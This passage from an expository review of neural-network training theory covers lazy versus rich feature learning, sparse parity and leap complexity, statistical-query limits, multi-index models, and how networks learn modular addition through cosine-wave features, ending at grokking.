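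*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of networks and measures laziness by comparing the last hidden layer with the outputs. The score is 0 if the hidden layer has only the directions that the outputs need, for example ten for ten classes, and approaches 1 if it has many others. This measure is based on the low-rank bias of rich training. In the table, CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

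| Network and data | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Score (0 = richest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | without batch normalisation | 99.5% | 21.7% | 0.66 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | with batch normalisation | 100% | 72.0% | 0.073 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | correct labels | 100% | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | fully shuffled labels | 100% | 9.5% | 0.034 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | all layers | 100% | 99.1% | 0.043 |
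| Convolutional network, MNIST | last layer only | 99.7% | 96.8% | 0.51 |

Most of the successful image classifiers that Nam and colleagues tested were clearly rich, but a conventional design can be lazy unintentionally. For example, VGG-16 became rich only with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. Language models may also be close to lazy during fine-tuning, as discussed later.

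The feature-learning limit has also had practical uses. Yang and Hu derived the maximal update parametrisation, a scaling in which every layer changes as much as it can without diverging. In results that Simon and colleagues show for transformers, the architecture behind language models, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths with this scaling but fell with width under the standard one. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths.

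### The cost of fixed features in examples

Chizat and colleagues also ran the teacher-student experiment with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons. The test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it reached the level of the linearised model. With the 1/√n scaling, which makes training lazy, wider students still generalised poorly, while with 1/n their test loss stayed close to zero.

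A counting argument shows why fixed features need so many examples. After training on 1,000 examples, a lazy network that started from zero output is a weighted sum of 1,000 functions, one K(x, xᵢ) per example. These functions depend on the inputs and the initial weights but not on the target. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is the square of the input's component along one unknown direction, minus its average. The possible targets span a space of 5,049 dimensions. Whatever the kernel, 1,000 fixed functions can capture at most 1,000/5,049, or about 20%, of the target's variance, averaged over all directions.

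A network that learns features only has to find the direction, which is a list of 100 numbers. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods to learn targets that depend on a few directions of random inputs. Something similar may happen with real images. When Nam and colleagues trained ResNet18 on increasing amounts of CIFAR-10, its error and laziness score both began to fall faster at around 1,000 images. This correlation in one network doesn't establish that feature learning caused the improvement.

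Learned features can also make generalisation worse. Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image and a random label into those of each test image. A fully trained network relied on the label pixels and did badly on the test images. A network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (October 2026) finds some settings where feature learning improves generalisation and others where it makes it worse.

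### What counts as feature learning

Theorists require, at minimum, that hidden activations change. Yang and Hu define this precisely as a change in the last hidden layer, on some input, that does not vanish as the width grows. The definition covers both useful and useless changes. A network can also meet it when training is exactly linear. Yang and Hu give one such case as an exception to their dichotomy. If a two-layer linear network trains only its first layer, its output is a linear function of the trained weights however far they move.

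Layers before the last can also learn during lazy training. In the kernel formula above, half of K(x, x) comes from the incoming weights. Jacot and colleagues remarked in 2018 that each hidden activation changes less in wider networks, but that the changes are collectively significant and allow the lower layers to learn. Whether this counts as "feature learning" depends on whether one looks at single neurons or at their combined effect.

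Nam and colleagues object to measuring feature learning by how much a kernel has changed. When they combined strong weight decay with a negligible learning rate, the similarity between the last layer's initial and final kernels fell from 1 to 0.20, which would normally indicate rich training, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also object to using accuracy to measure richness. ResNet18's training is about as rich on shuffled labels as on correct ones, even though the network cannot generalise from shuffled labels.

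Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, instead judge features by their usefulness for the task. They treat the activations for all images of one class as a cloud of points and measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. In their experiments, richer training increased this measure more. The measure also distinguished stages and strategies within rich training that a single lazy-to-rich scale would miss. Both groups checked their measures by varying the output or target scale, as in the original experiment, so the two measures can agree in those tests and still differ for a network trained on shuffled labels.

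Other researchers describe feature learning by how the kernel changes. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) prove in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* that one large gradient step in a two-layer network amplifies the kernel's eigenvalues in directions aligned with the target and mixes some of its leading eigenfunctions. The network therefore gains new fixed features as well as new weights on the old ones. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the exact error equation with a changing kernel. They argue that random noise in training pushes the kernel to learn smooth functions fastest, because more parameter settings produce changes in those directions. Their derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of the noise from ordinary batches of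 examples.

None of these definitions covers what a feature means. *Lecture notes* (2026) traces the term to the observation that neurons become selective for patterns relevant to the task. The student with α = 0.1 fits that description because its neurons line up with the teacher's. The student with α = 30 reduces its loss with nearly the same random neurons it started with, and the MNIST network in the table fits 99.7% of its training images with only its last layer trained. A network can therefore fit its data without reorganising internally, so a low training loss is not evidence that it has formed a circuit for the task.

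## Parity functions: finding the inputs that matter

Some tasks are nearly impossible to learn for a network that keeps its random starting features, and sparse parity is the standard example. An input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of k of them. Only the labelled examples reveal which k bits matter. If the relevant bits are 2, 5 and 9, the label is x₂x₅x₉, which is +1 when an even number of the three are −1.

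A small network can represent any such function. For k = 2, two ReLU neurons and a constant are enough:

x₁x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

For larger k, the label depends only on the sum of the relevant bits. The sum takes k + 1 values, and the label flips from each value to the next. A network can compute this pattern using k ReLU neurons with suitable constants.

The task also doesn't require much data in principle. With n = 101 and k = 4, there are about 4.1 million possible sets of relevant bits. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 30 examples almost always leave only the right one. The search for that set is difficult. A learner who knows three of the four relevant bits still can't predict the label better than chance, because the fourth bit reverses the label half the time.

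### The first gradient

At the start of training the network's output is close to zero, so the error e is close to the label y. The update rule for a neuron's incoming weights then becomes

dwᵢ/dt ≈ a × E[y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x)]

where a is the neuron's outgoing weight and E is the average over all inputs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that this average already differs between relevant and irrelevant bits. Since xᵢ² = 1, multiplying y by a relevant bit removes that bit from the product and leaves k − 1 bits. Multiplying y by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. The slope σ′(w·x) correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

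With n = 5, k = 2 and bits 1 and 2 relevant, a ReLU neuron whose five incoming weights all equal 1 has slope 1 on the 16 inputs with a positive sum and slope 0 on the other 16. For bit 1, y·x₁ = x₂. Among the 16 inputs with slope 1, x₂ is +1 in 11 and −1 in 5, so the signal is (11 − 5)/32 = 0.1875. For bit 3, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 in 7 of the 16 and −1 in 9, so the signal is (7 − 9)/32 = −0.0625. If a is positive, the first step raises the weights on bits 1 and 2 and lowers the other three, although all five weights started equal.

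If the initial weights are a random mix of +1 and −1, the signals keep their sizes and only their signs change. In about half of the neurons, the relevant weights then move away from zero.

The signal shrinks quickly as k grows. The table gives exact values for the same kind of neuron with n = 101. Each example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the average, so an estimate from N examples has a random error of roughly 1/√N. Detecting a signal of size s therefore takes on the order of 1/s² examples.

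| k | Signal, relevant bits | Signal, irrelevant bits | Examples needed (1/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | −0.00040 | 630 |
| 4 | −0.00040 | 0.000012 | 6.2 million |
| 6 | 0.000012 | −0.00000065 | 6.5 billion |

Barak and colleagues proved that the two signals differ in size by order n^(−(k−1)/2) when n is at least 4k. The number of examples needed therefore grows as n^(k−1). For odd k above 1, both signals are exactly zero in this neuron, so it needs a constant term inside the activation function to get any signal.

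### Why the loss stays flat

When networks learn sparse parities, the loss typically stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. Barak and colleagues found that the gap between relevant and irrelevant weights grows throughout the plateau, without a visible effect on the loss. This suggests that training makes gradual progress rather than finding the right bits by chance through random noise, even though blind search also takes a number of steps that grows as a power of n, the number of input bits.

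A simplified neuron shows how this is possible. With a smooth activation function and small weights, gradient descent changes each relevant weight at a rate proportional to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. Suppose k = 4 and n = 100, all four relevant weights start at 1/√n = 0.1, and the constant of proportionality is 1. Each weight then follows dw/dt = w³. The weights take 49.5 time units to grow from 0.1 to 1, and they spend 37.5 of those, about three quarters, doubling from 0.1 to 0.2.

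The neuron's contribution to the output is proportional to the product of the four weights. When the weights have doubled, their product has risen sixteenfold, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0016, and the loss has fallen by about 0.3%. Nearly all of the visible improvement comes in the last quarter.

The same case explains the number of training steps. If every step uses one fresh example, each weight also gets random pushes, which add up to about η√T after T steps with learning rate η. To keep their sum below the initial weight of 1/√n while the total time ηT reaches about n^(k/2−1), the learning rate must be about n^(−k/2). The run then takes about n^(k−1) steps, here about a million.

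Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proved this step count, up to logarithmic factors, for a product of k Gaussian inputs. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each gradient from one or a few random examples.) In their setting, if the first layer's training stops earlier by a few powers of log n, its weights are still almost where they started. If the network is also narrow, even the best possible output layer then explains almost none of the target, so the progress made during this kind of plateau is not yet usable.

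### Staircases and leaps

The product x₁x₂x₃ becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains some of its parts, as in the "staircase" x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The staircase depends on the same three bits as the product alone, though it looks more complicated.

In the simplified neuron, each term of the target pushes a weight by the product of the other weights in that term. If all weights start at 0.1, a target of x₁x₂x₃ alone pushes each of the three weights with a strength of 0.01. The staircase pushes the weight on bit 1 with a strength of 1.11, mostly because of the term x₁, the weight on bit 2 with 0.11, and the weight on bit 3 with 0.01. The pushes on the later weights grow as the network learns the earlier bits. Once the first weight reaches 1, the push on the second rises to 1.1, and once both are at 1, the push on the third rises to 1.

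Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a function to measure this. They write the function as a sum of products of bits and count the new bits that each product adds to those before it. The leap is the largest of these counts, with the products ordered to keep it as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase, 3 for x₁x₂x₃ and 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃.

They conjecture that a network trained on fresh examples needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a function with leap L, or about n steps if L is 1. Each step takes about n operations per neuron, so the total time is about n^L, or n² if L is 1. The conjecture covers fully connected networks with random initial weights, and targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs, except targets with rare coincidences among their coefficients. The table applies their results to products of up to six bits, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kernel methods have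 fixed features, as lazy networks do.

| Target | Leap | Examples, kernel method | Examples, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁶ | n⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n⁶ | n² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n⁶ | n |

With n = 100, adding x₁x₂x₃ to the six-bit product reduces the number of examples the network needs from about 10¹⁰ to about 10⁴. The added term doesn't help a kernel method, because its features are fixed and cannot use what training has already found. The number of examples it needs depends only on the largest product.

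The proof is narrower than the conjecture. It covers Gaussian inputs, certain nested sums of products, and two-layer networks that train their first layer before their second, with the size of the weights capped during training. Ordinary training behaved similarly in experiments. On inputs of 100 random bits, a network with 300 hidden neurons learned a target built from products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing all the bits of the one before. It took roughly n steps to learn the first product, n³ for each of the next two and n⁴ for the last, and the loss plateaued before each drop. Deep linear networks show the same saddle-to-saddle pattern, but here the length of each plateau depends on how many new bits the next product adds.

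A network that finds the relevant inputs may still be slow to learn how to combine them. In another experiment, with 50 Gaussian inputs and the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a wide two-layer network soon had large weights on the right three inputs but struggled to fit the products. A five-layer network reached a better fit faster, even though two layers are easily enough to approximate this function.

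For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, such as z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, which are uncorrelated with one another. The leap then counts degrees, so z³ − 3z alone has leap 3. When Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network on this target with 500 inputs, the loss got stuck on a plateau. Adding the term z to the target removed the plateau.

### What statistical-query bounds prove

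The usual argument that a better network or loss could not avoid these learning times comes from the statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner never sees individual examples. Instead, it chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of up to a tolerance τ. A gradient is a list of such averages, one for each parameter.

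Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs. For this reason, no function can have a correlation above τ with more than 1/τ² of them. If the answer to a query is what random labels would give, it therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With about n^k possible sets of relevant bits, the number of queries T must satisfy

T/τ² ≥ a constant times n^k

For n = 101, k = 4 and τ = 0.01, searching the 4.1 million candidates takes at least 408 queries. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, so using fresh examples for every query takes about four million examples in total. The learning times that Barak and colleagues observed are close to this limit and also grow as n raised to a power proportional to k.

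Some algorithms can still learn parity easily despite the bound. When the labels have no errors, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, finds the relevant bits from little more than n examples. It can do this because it uses each example exactly rather than averaging over them. The bound also does not limit a learner with exact gradients, since τ is then zero.

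The statistical-query model is less closely connected to real training than many papers suggest. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that it lets an adversary choose the errors, whereas the noise in SGD comes from the random choice of examples. They cite earlier proofs that SGD can learn parities with a highly artificial network, which the statistical-query bound would seem to rule out. SGD also does better than the model predicts in several other problems.

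Barzilai and Shamir derived limits for ordinary SGD directly. When the average gradient is tiny compared with the noise from single examples, the first layer's weights move almost like a random walk. However long a random walk in n dimensions continues, its alignment with any particular direction stays at only about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. The proof assumes that rare, extreme gradients don't dominate the updates. It applies to many architectures with a linear first layer, including transformers.

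They apply this to single-index models, in which the label depends on one unknown direction of a Gaussian input. The information exponent k* is the degree of the lowest nonconstant Hermite polynomial in the target. SGD with one fresh example per step needs at least about n^(k*−1) examples, or n if k* is 1. For certain periodic targets, which resemble parities on continuous inputs, two-layer networks need more examples than any power of n. These results are much stronger evidence than the older bounds that such targets are hard for standard training.

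### Using an example twice

These learning times assume fresh examples, but practical training usually passes over the same data many times. Reusing examples lets gradient descent use information that a single pass with squared error misses. A step on an example (x, y) shifts a neuron's input on that example by an amount proportional to y. If the next step uses the same example, its gradient contains y × σ′(w·x + cy), where c depends on the learning rate. This term is nonlinear in y, so the network can respond to correlations with y² or other transformations of y.

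Suppose the label is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along an unknown direction. Then y has no correlation with z, the information exponent is 3, and a single pass needs about n² examples. But y − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², so y exceeds 2 exactly when z does. A learner that tests whether y is above 2 therefore gets direct information about the unknown direction.

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) use the generative exponent in *The Generative Leap*. This is the lowest degree of a polynomial in z that correlates with any function of the label, and here it is 1 instead of 3. They report that several 2024 papers showed that SGD with reused examples depends on the generative exponent rather than the information exponent in single-index models. The older lower bounds therefore apply to single-pass training and can greatly overestimate the difficulty of training with repeated data.

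Parity does not get this benefit. Its label y is always +1 or −1, so any function of y has the form a + by, and transforming the label adds no information. Reuse can still reduce the number of examples needed by averaging out noise. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that when training can reuse examples, about n^(L/2) are enough for leap L ≥ 2. For a four-bit parity, that would be n² instead of n³.

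### From bits to directions

In a multi-index model, the label depends on r unknown directions of an n-dimensional input, with r much smaller than n. The network has to find the subspace that these directions span, rather than k relevant bits. One example is Gaussian parity, where the label is the product of the signs of r components.

Damian and colleagues extend the generative exponent to several directions by letting a learner use the directions it has already found. Their generative leap exponent g is the degree needed at the hardest stage. They prove that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials need about n^(g/2) examples, or n if g is at most 2, and give an algorithm that needs no more than that. For Gaussian parity, g equals r. Each term of a polynomial of degree below r leaves out at least one direction, and reversing that direction reverses the label but not the term, so their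 correlation cancels.

Most common targets are easier to learn than parities, and networks can learn many of them almost as efficiently as any method could. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of polynomial targets with about n examples and about n² time. Earlier proofs for networks either required about n² examples or covered a narrower class of targets.

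The mechanism follows from the update rule. Their activation function behaves like a square near zero, so σ′(w·x) ≈ w·x. For squared error, the push on a neuron's incoming weights is then approximately

(average of y × x × xᵀ) × w

The matrix in brackets has large eigenvalues along the target's directions and smaller ones from the randomness of a finite dataset. Each step multiplies w by roughly this matrix, as in power iteration, which numerical software uses to find leading eigenvectors. Suppose two relevant directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and a noise direction has 0.5. After 10 steps, components that started equal have sizes 1, 0.11 and 0.001. After 50 steps, the component along the second relevant direction has shrunk to 0.00001, and every neuron's weight vector points almost exactly along the first.

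Training of the first layer therefore has to stop after the noise has faded but before all neurons collapse onto one direction. Zhang and colleagues train the second layer only after that, so their proof does not describe the usual joint training. The proof also requires the matrix to detect all of the target's directions at once. For Gaussian parity with three or more directions, the matrix averages to zero over all inputs, so it detects none of them.

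Their condition also rules out targets in which one direction must be found before the others can be detected. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) gives the example y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, where each zᵢ is the sign of one component of the input. A method that looks for all three directions at once needs about n^(3/2) examples, while one that finds z₁ first and uses it to find the other two needs about n. The paper also shows that using the fewest examples and running in the shortest time can require different procedures. Its bounds suggest that no algorithm achieves both, though it is still a conjecture that they apply to all efficient algorithms.

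### Learning a subspace on a plateau

A network can also have useful features while its loss is still flat. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, trained two-layer ReLU networks from very small initial weights, updating both layers together. At each checkpoint, Kumar computed the input directions to which the output was most sensitive and compared them with the target's directions, using an alignment score that is 1 if the network has found every direction exactly. In a separate test, Kumar froze the hidden neurons and fitted a new output layer with a fixed limit on its weights.

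One target was the product of x₂ and a smooth ReLU-like function of x₁. Averaged over 50 initialisations, the alignment rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, while the loss stayed near its initial value of 1. The refitted output layer's error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, so it could predict more than half the target's variance from the hidden neurons while the network's own output predicted almost none.

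These features became usable much earlier than those in Abbe and colleagues' single-product theorem because the plateau had a different cause. With tiny initial weights, the neurons can turn towards the right directions long before the output is large enough to affect the loss. In the parity example, the neurons barely turn until near the end. The two situations look the same on a loss curve, but refitting the output layer can distinguish them.

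Kumar also proved that improvement occurs on a plateau for a family of targets built from cubic-like functions, provided that training uses exact average gradients and very small weights. The two-input product above is outside that family, and the theorem gives no useful estimate of how much data a real run needs. In the experiment, many neurons responded to mixtures of x₁ and x₂ even after the network had found the right plane, so an interpretability researcher looking for one neuron per input would have missed much of what the network had learned.

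In *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) analyse an infinitely wide network with a single-index target, where the second layer learns faster than the first by a factor of 1/ε. They prove that the network learns the target's constant part within a time of about ε log(1/ε) and its linear part within about √ε log(1/ε). When it begins to learn the quadratic part, a small fraction of the neurons grows strongly and the rest rearrange in a way that preserves what the network has already learned. Gerbelot and Mourrat show that an earlier calculation was not justified in ignoring the previously learned parts.

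### A "feature ODE" for the loss curve

Exact equations for all the neurons are hard to solve, so Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replaced them with a much simpler system. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary fully connected network, and ODE for ordinary differential equation.) Their substitute model scales each input by a trainable number aᵢ, forms all products of the scaled inputs and gives each product a trainable output weight b. For the target x₁x₂, with inputs rescaled to variance 1, the loss is

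½(1 − c × b × a₁ × a₂)²

where c depends on the activation function and the inputs' variances. This is the loss of a three-layer linear network with one weight per layer, so the plateau and the sudden drop appear for the same reason as before. For a staircase, the equations predict one drop in the loss for each term.

In experiments with Gaussian inputs of unequal variance, the loss curves of real two-layer networks roughly followed these predictions for simple targets. The equations also predict that, other things being equal, a network learns x₁² − 1 in √2 times fewer steps than x₁x₂, because the scale a₁ appears twice in the product for x₁² − 1 and so grows faster. Real networks showed this difference too.

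The good fit is surprising because the substitute model has no individual neurons, and Turnbull and colleagues did not derive it from the real equations through controlled approximations. On x₁ + x₁x₂, the network's neurons clearly specialised, with some responding much more strongly than others, yet the substitute model still predicted the loss well. For other targets, specialisation mattered more and the predictions were less accurate. An accurate prediction of the loss curve is therefore weak evidence about how the neurons specialise.

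### Multilayer perceptrons and transformers on noisy parity

Most of this theory concerns fully connected networks. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a three-layer perceptron with a three-block transformer on parities in which about half the bits were relevant. Paren varied the difficulty by changing the number of bits, and in some experiments made a fixed share of the labels wrong.

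The perceptron overfitted noisy labels more easily than the transformer, but it learned longer parities and improved steadily with more data. The transformer had difficulty learning long parities even with plenty of data. Paren interprets this as the transformer having a stronger bias towards simple functions. However, the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and more regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Paren also cites an opposing theoretical result, that a single attention head can efficiently identify the relevant bits where a comparable perceptron cannot.

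With a fixed number of training steps, a larger training set meant fewer passes over each example and sometimes lowered the transformer's final accuracy. Accuracy on the training examples also fell, so the transformer was learning more slowly rather than generalising less well. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, so that each example appeared about 320 times on average, the slowdown shrank but did not disappear. The transformed-label argument for reusing examples can't explain this result, because parity labels take only two values.

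## Modular addition: from memorised answers to a trigonometric algorithm

In addition modulo p, a network receives two whole numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 and has to output the remainder of x + y after division by p. With p = 23, 5 + 9 gives 14 and 15 + 12 gives 4. Each number is encoded as a list of p entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so the list for 5 is no more similar to the list for 6 than to the list for 20. Networks trained on part of the addition table often memorise the answers first and much later learn a rule that uses sine and cosine waves.

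### The finished algorithm

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest description. The paper studies a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on all 529 input pairs for p = 23. Each neuron has one incoming weight θ[x] for each number x, which it uses for both inputs, and one outgoing weight ξ[j] for each possible answer j. For the input (x, y), the neuron adds ReLU(θ[x] + θ[y]) × ξ[j] to the score of answer j, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

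After training, a neuron's 23 incoming weights lie almost exactly on a cosine wave, and so do its 23 outgoing weights:

θ[x] = α cos(ωx + φ)

ξ[j] = β cos(ωj + ψ), with ω = 2πk/23

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave completes between 0 and 23, and there are 11 distinct frequencies. The angles φ and ψ, called phases, shift the waves sideways. Each neuron has a single frequency, which is the same in both layers, and its output phase is twice its input phase, so ψ = 2φ. Across the network, all 11 frequencies occur, the phases within each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, and the sizes α and β are similar from neuron to neuron.

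The calculation is simplest if the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, it dropped to about 4%, which is chance. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x terms cancel between neurons with opposite phases. That leaves only the symmetric |x| terms, which a square can replace.

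With α = β = 1, a squaring neuron adds

[cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ)]² × cos(ωj + 2φ)

to the score of answer j. Multiplying this out gives a sum of waves. In some of them the phase φ cancels, because the output phase is exactly twice the input phase. The others still contain φ and average to zero over neurons with evenly spread phases. The average is

½cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2y − j))

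For x = 5 and y = 9, we sum over all 11 frequencies. The sum of cos(ωn) is 11 if n is a multiple of 23 and −½ for any other whole number n.

| Answer j | From ½cos(ω(14 − j)) | From ¼cos(ω(10 − j)) | From ¼cos(ω(18 − j)) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 5.25 |
| 10 | −0.25 | 2.75 | −0.125 | 2.375 |
| 18 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 2.75 | 2.375 |
| any other | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

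The correct answer, 14, has the highest score, with two false peaks at 5 + 5 and 9 + 9. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, gives 14 a probability of 85%. If every weight were 26% larger, all scores would double and that probability would be 99.3%.

The false peaks have a simple origin. For a single frequency, the average above equals

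cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × cos(ω(x + y − j))

which is always highest at the correct answer. But the first factor depends on the difference between the inputs. For 5 and 9 it is 0.98 at frequency 6 and 0.005 at frequency 3, so neurons with frequency 3 contribute almost nothing to this sum. This unevenness across frequencies produces the extra peaks. It also means that a network with only one frequency would be nearly silent on some pairs.

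He and colleagues measured how variety in neurons' frequencies and phases affects loss by constructing networks of 128 neurons with weights of a fixed size. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11. With all 11 frequencies but phases from only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing at random.

### Phases align and frequencies compete

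Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, and the discrete Fourier transform finds their sizes and phases. A neuron with random initial weights therefore starts as a mixture of all 11 frequencies. He and colleagues analysed how it loses ten of them, using squared activations, very small weights and gradient flow on the full table. Under these conditions each frequency in each neuron evolves independently of all the others. If D = 2φ − ψ is the misalignment between its two phases, its sizes follow

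dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

The phases also shift, while the product α²β sin D stays constant, so D must approach zero as the sizes grow. If D starts above 90 degrees, its cosine is negative and the wave shrinks until the phases have shifted far enough for it to grow.

Small initial advantages again become large ones. Suppose three frequencies in one neuron start at the same size with misalignments of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. By the time the first has grown 100-fold, the second has grown about ninefold and the third has not quite doubled. A larger initial size has a similar effect. If two frequencies are both aligned but one starts 10% larger, the larger one reaches 100 times the smaller one's initial size by the time the smaller one has grown about eightfold.

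He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism and prove that if all frequencies start at equal size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. A neuron's final frequency therefore depends on its random initial weights. With hundreds of neurons, this randomness averages out, and some neurons end up at each frequency.

When He and colleagues started ReLU neurons on a single frequency, small waves appeared at multiples of it. They calculated that training pushes the incoming weights towards the third multiple about a ninth as strongly as towards the original frequency, and towards the fifth about a twenty-fifth as strongly. ReLU networks also trained more reliably than networks with square activations, where a few neurons that happened to start well aligned often grew so fast that they dominated the output and left the others undeveloped.

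### Alternating gradient flows

Each frequency grows independently only while the network's output is negligible. After that, the neurons affect each other through the shared error. Kunin and colleagues handle this with alternating gradient flows, an approximation for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. It divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to affect the output, and repeats two steps.

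In the first step, the active neurons stay fixed, so the remaining error is constant and each dormant neuron changes independently. Each one turns towards the direction that maximises its utility, defined as the average product of its output and the remaining error. It also grows, but a small neuron turns much faster than it grows, so it has usually found its direction before it is large enough to noticeably affect the network's output. The loss plateaus until the first dormant neuron reaches a size of about 1, which ends the step. In the second step, the active neurons, including the new one, minimise the loss together, and the loss drops. The remaining error then defines new utilities for the dormant neurons.

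Kunin and colleagues proved that this procedure matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks as the initial weights shrink to zero. There is no general proof yet, but in their simulations the predicted loss curves closely followed the actual ones.

For modular addition, they used squared error, squared activations and separate weights for x and y. They also replaced the single 1 with a template, an arbitrary list of p numbers that shifts by one place when the input goes up by one. They proved that the neurons with the highest utility are pure waves at the template's strongest frequency. Six neurons are enough to fit that frequency completely, which removes it from the error, and the network then learns the next strongest. In an experiment with p = 20, the template had frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, reducing the loss in three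 drops of about 76%, 19% and 5% of its initial value. The minimum wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long.

This is the same greedy order as in deep linear networks, with frequencies instead of singular vectors. With the usual one-hot encoding, however, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory predicts no order, and the order depends on the lottery inside each neuron.

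Separate weights for x and y also remove the false peaks. The two inputs can then have different phases, and averaging over the phase difference cancels the terms that peak at 2x and 2y.

### Why waves at all

Both analyses assume from the start that the weights should be written as sums of waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derived the waves from the training data. When the weights are small, the leading part of the gradient depends on the data only through a few tables of conditional probabilities. The important table for a given x lists how often each y occurs with each answer. In modular addition, this table pairs every y with y + x, so multiplying a list of numbers by it as a matrix shifts the list by x places.

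Cyclic shifts commute: shifting by 3 and then by 5 gives the same result as shifting by 5 and then by 3. Commuting matrices of this kind share a set of eigenvectors, which here are the waves of the Fourier transform, because shifting a wave changes only its phase. Writing the weights in terms of these waves separates the training equations into one small system per frequency.

The argument also makes predictions for other tasks. Wang and colleagues tried bitwise exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs 1 wherever they differ, on the numbers 0 to 63. Its tables also commute, but their shared eigenvectors are Hadamard patterns, lists of +1 and −1 that record the parity of some of a number's bits. As predicted, the neurons that grew in a trained network concentrated on single Hadamard patterns. So gradient descent picks out patterns that match the symmetry of the task,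 rather than favouring waves in general.

The theory also requires an activation function with a quadratic term near zero. Tanh has no such term, and networks using it generalised badly, while networks using a squared activation worked well. ReLU also worked, although the derivation does not cover it because of its kink at zero. The approximate gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the real one. But the derivation covers only the leading terms for small weights, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it holds throughout training.

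### Grokking

All of this concerns networks trained on the full table or close to it. A network that sees only part of the table can memorise those answers and fail on the rest, and often does for a long time. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for a dozen operations. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table, accuracy on the training pairs was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen pairs hardly changed until 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

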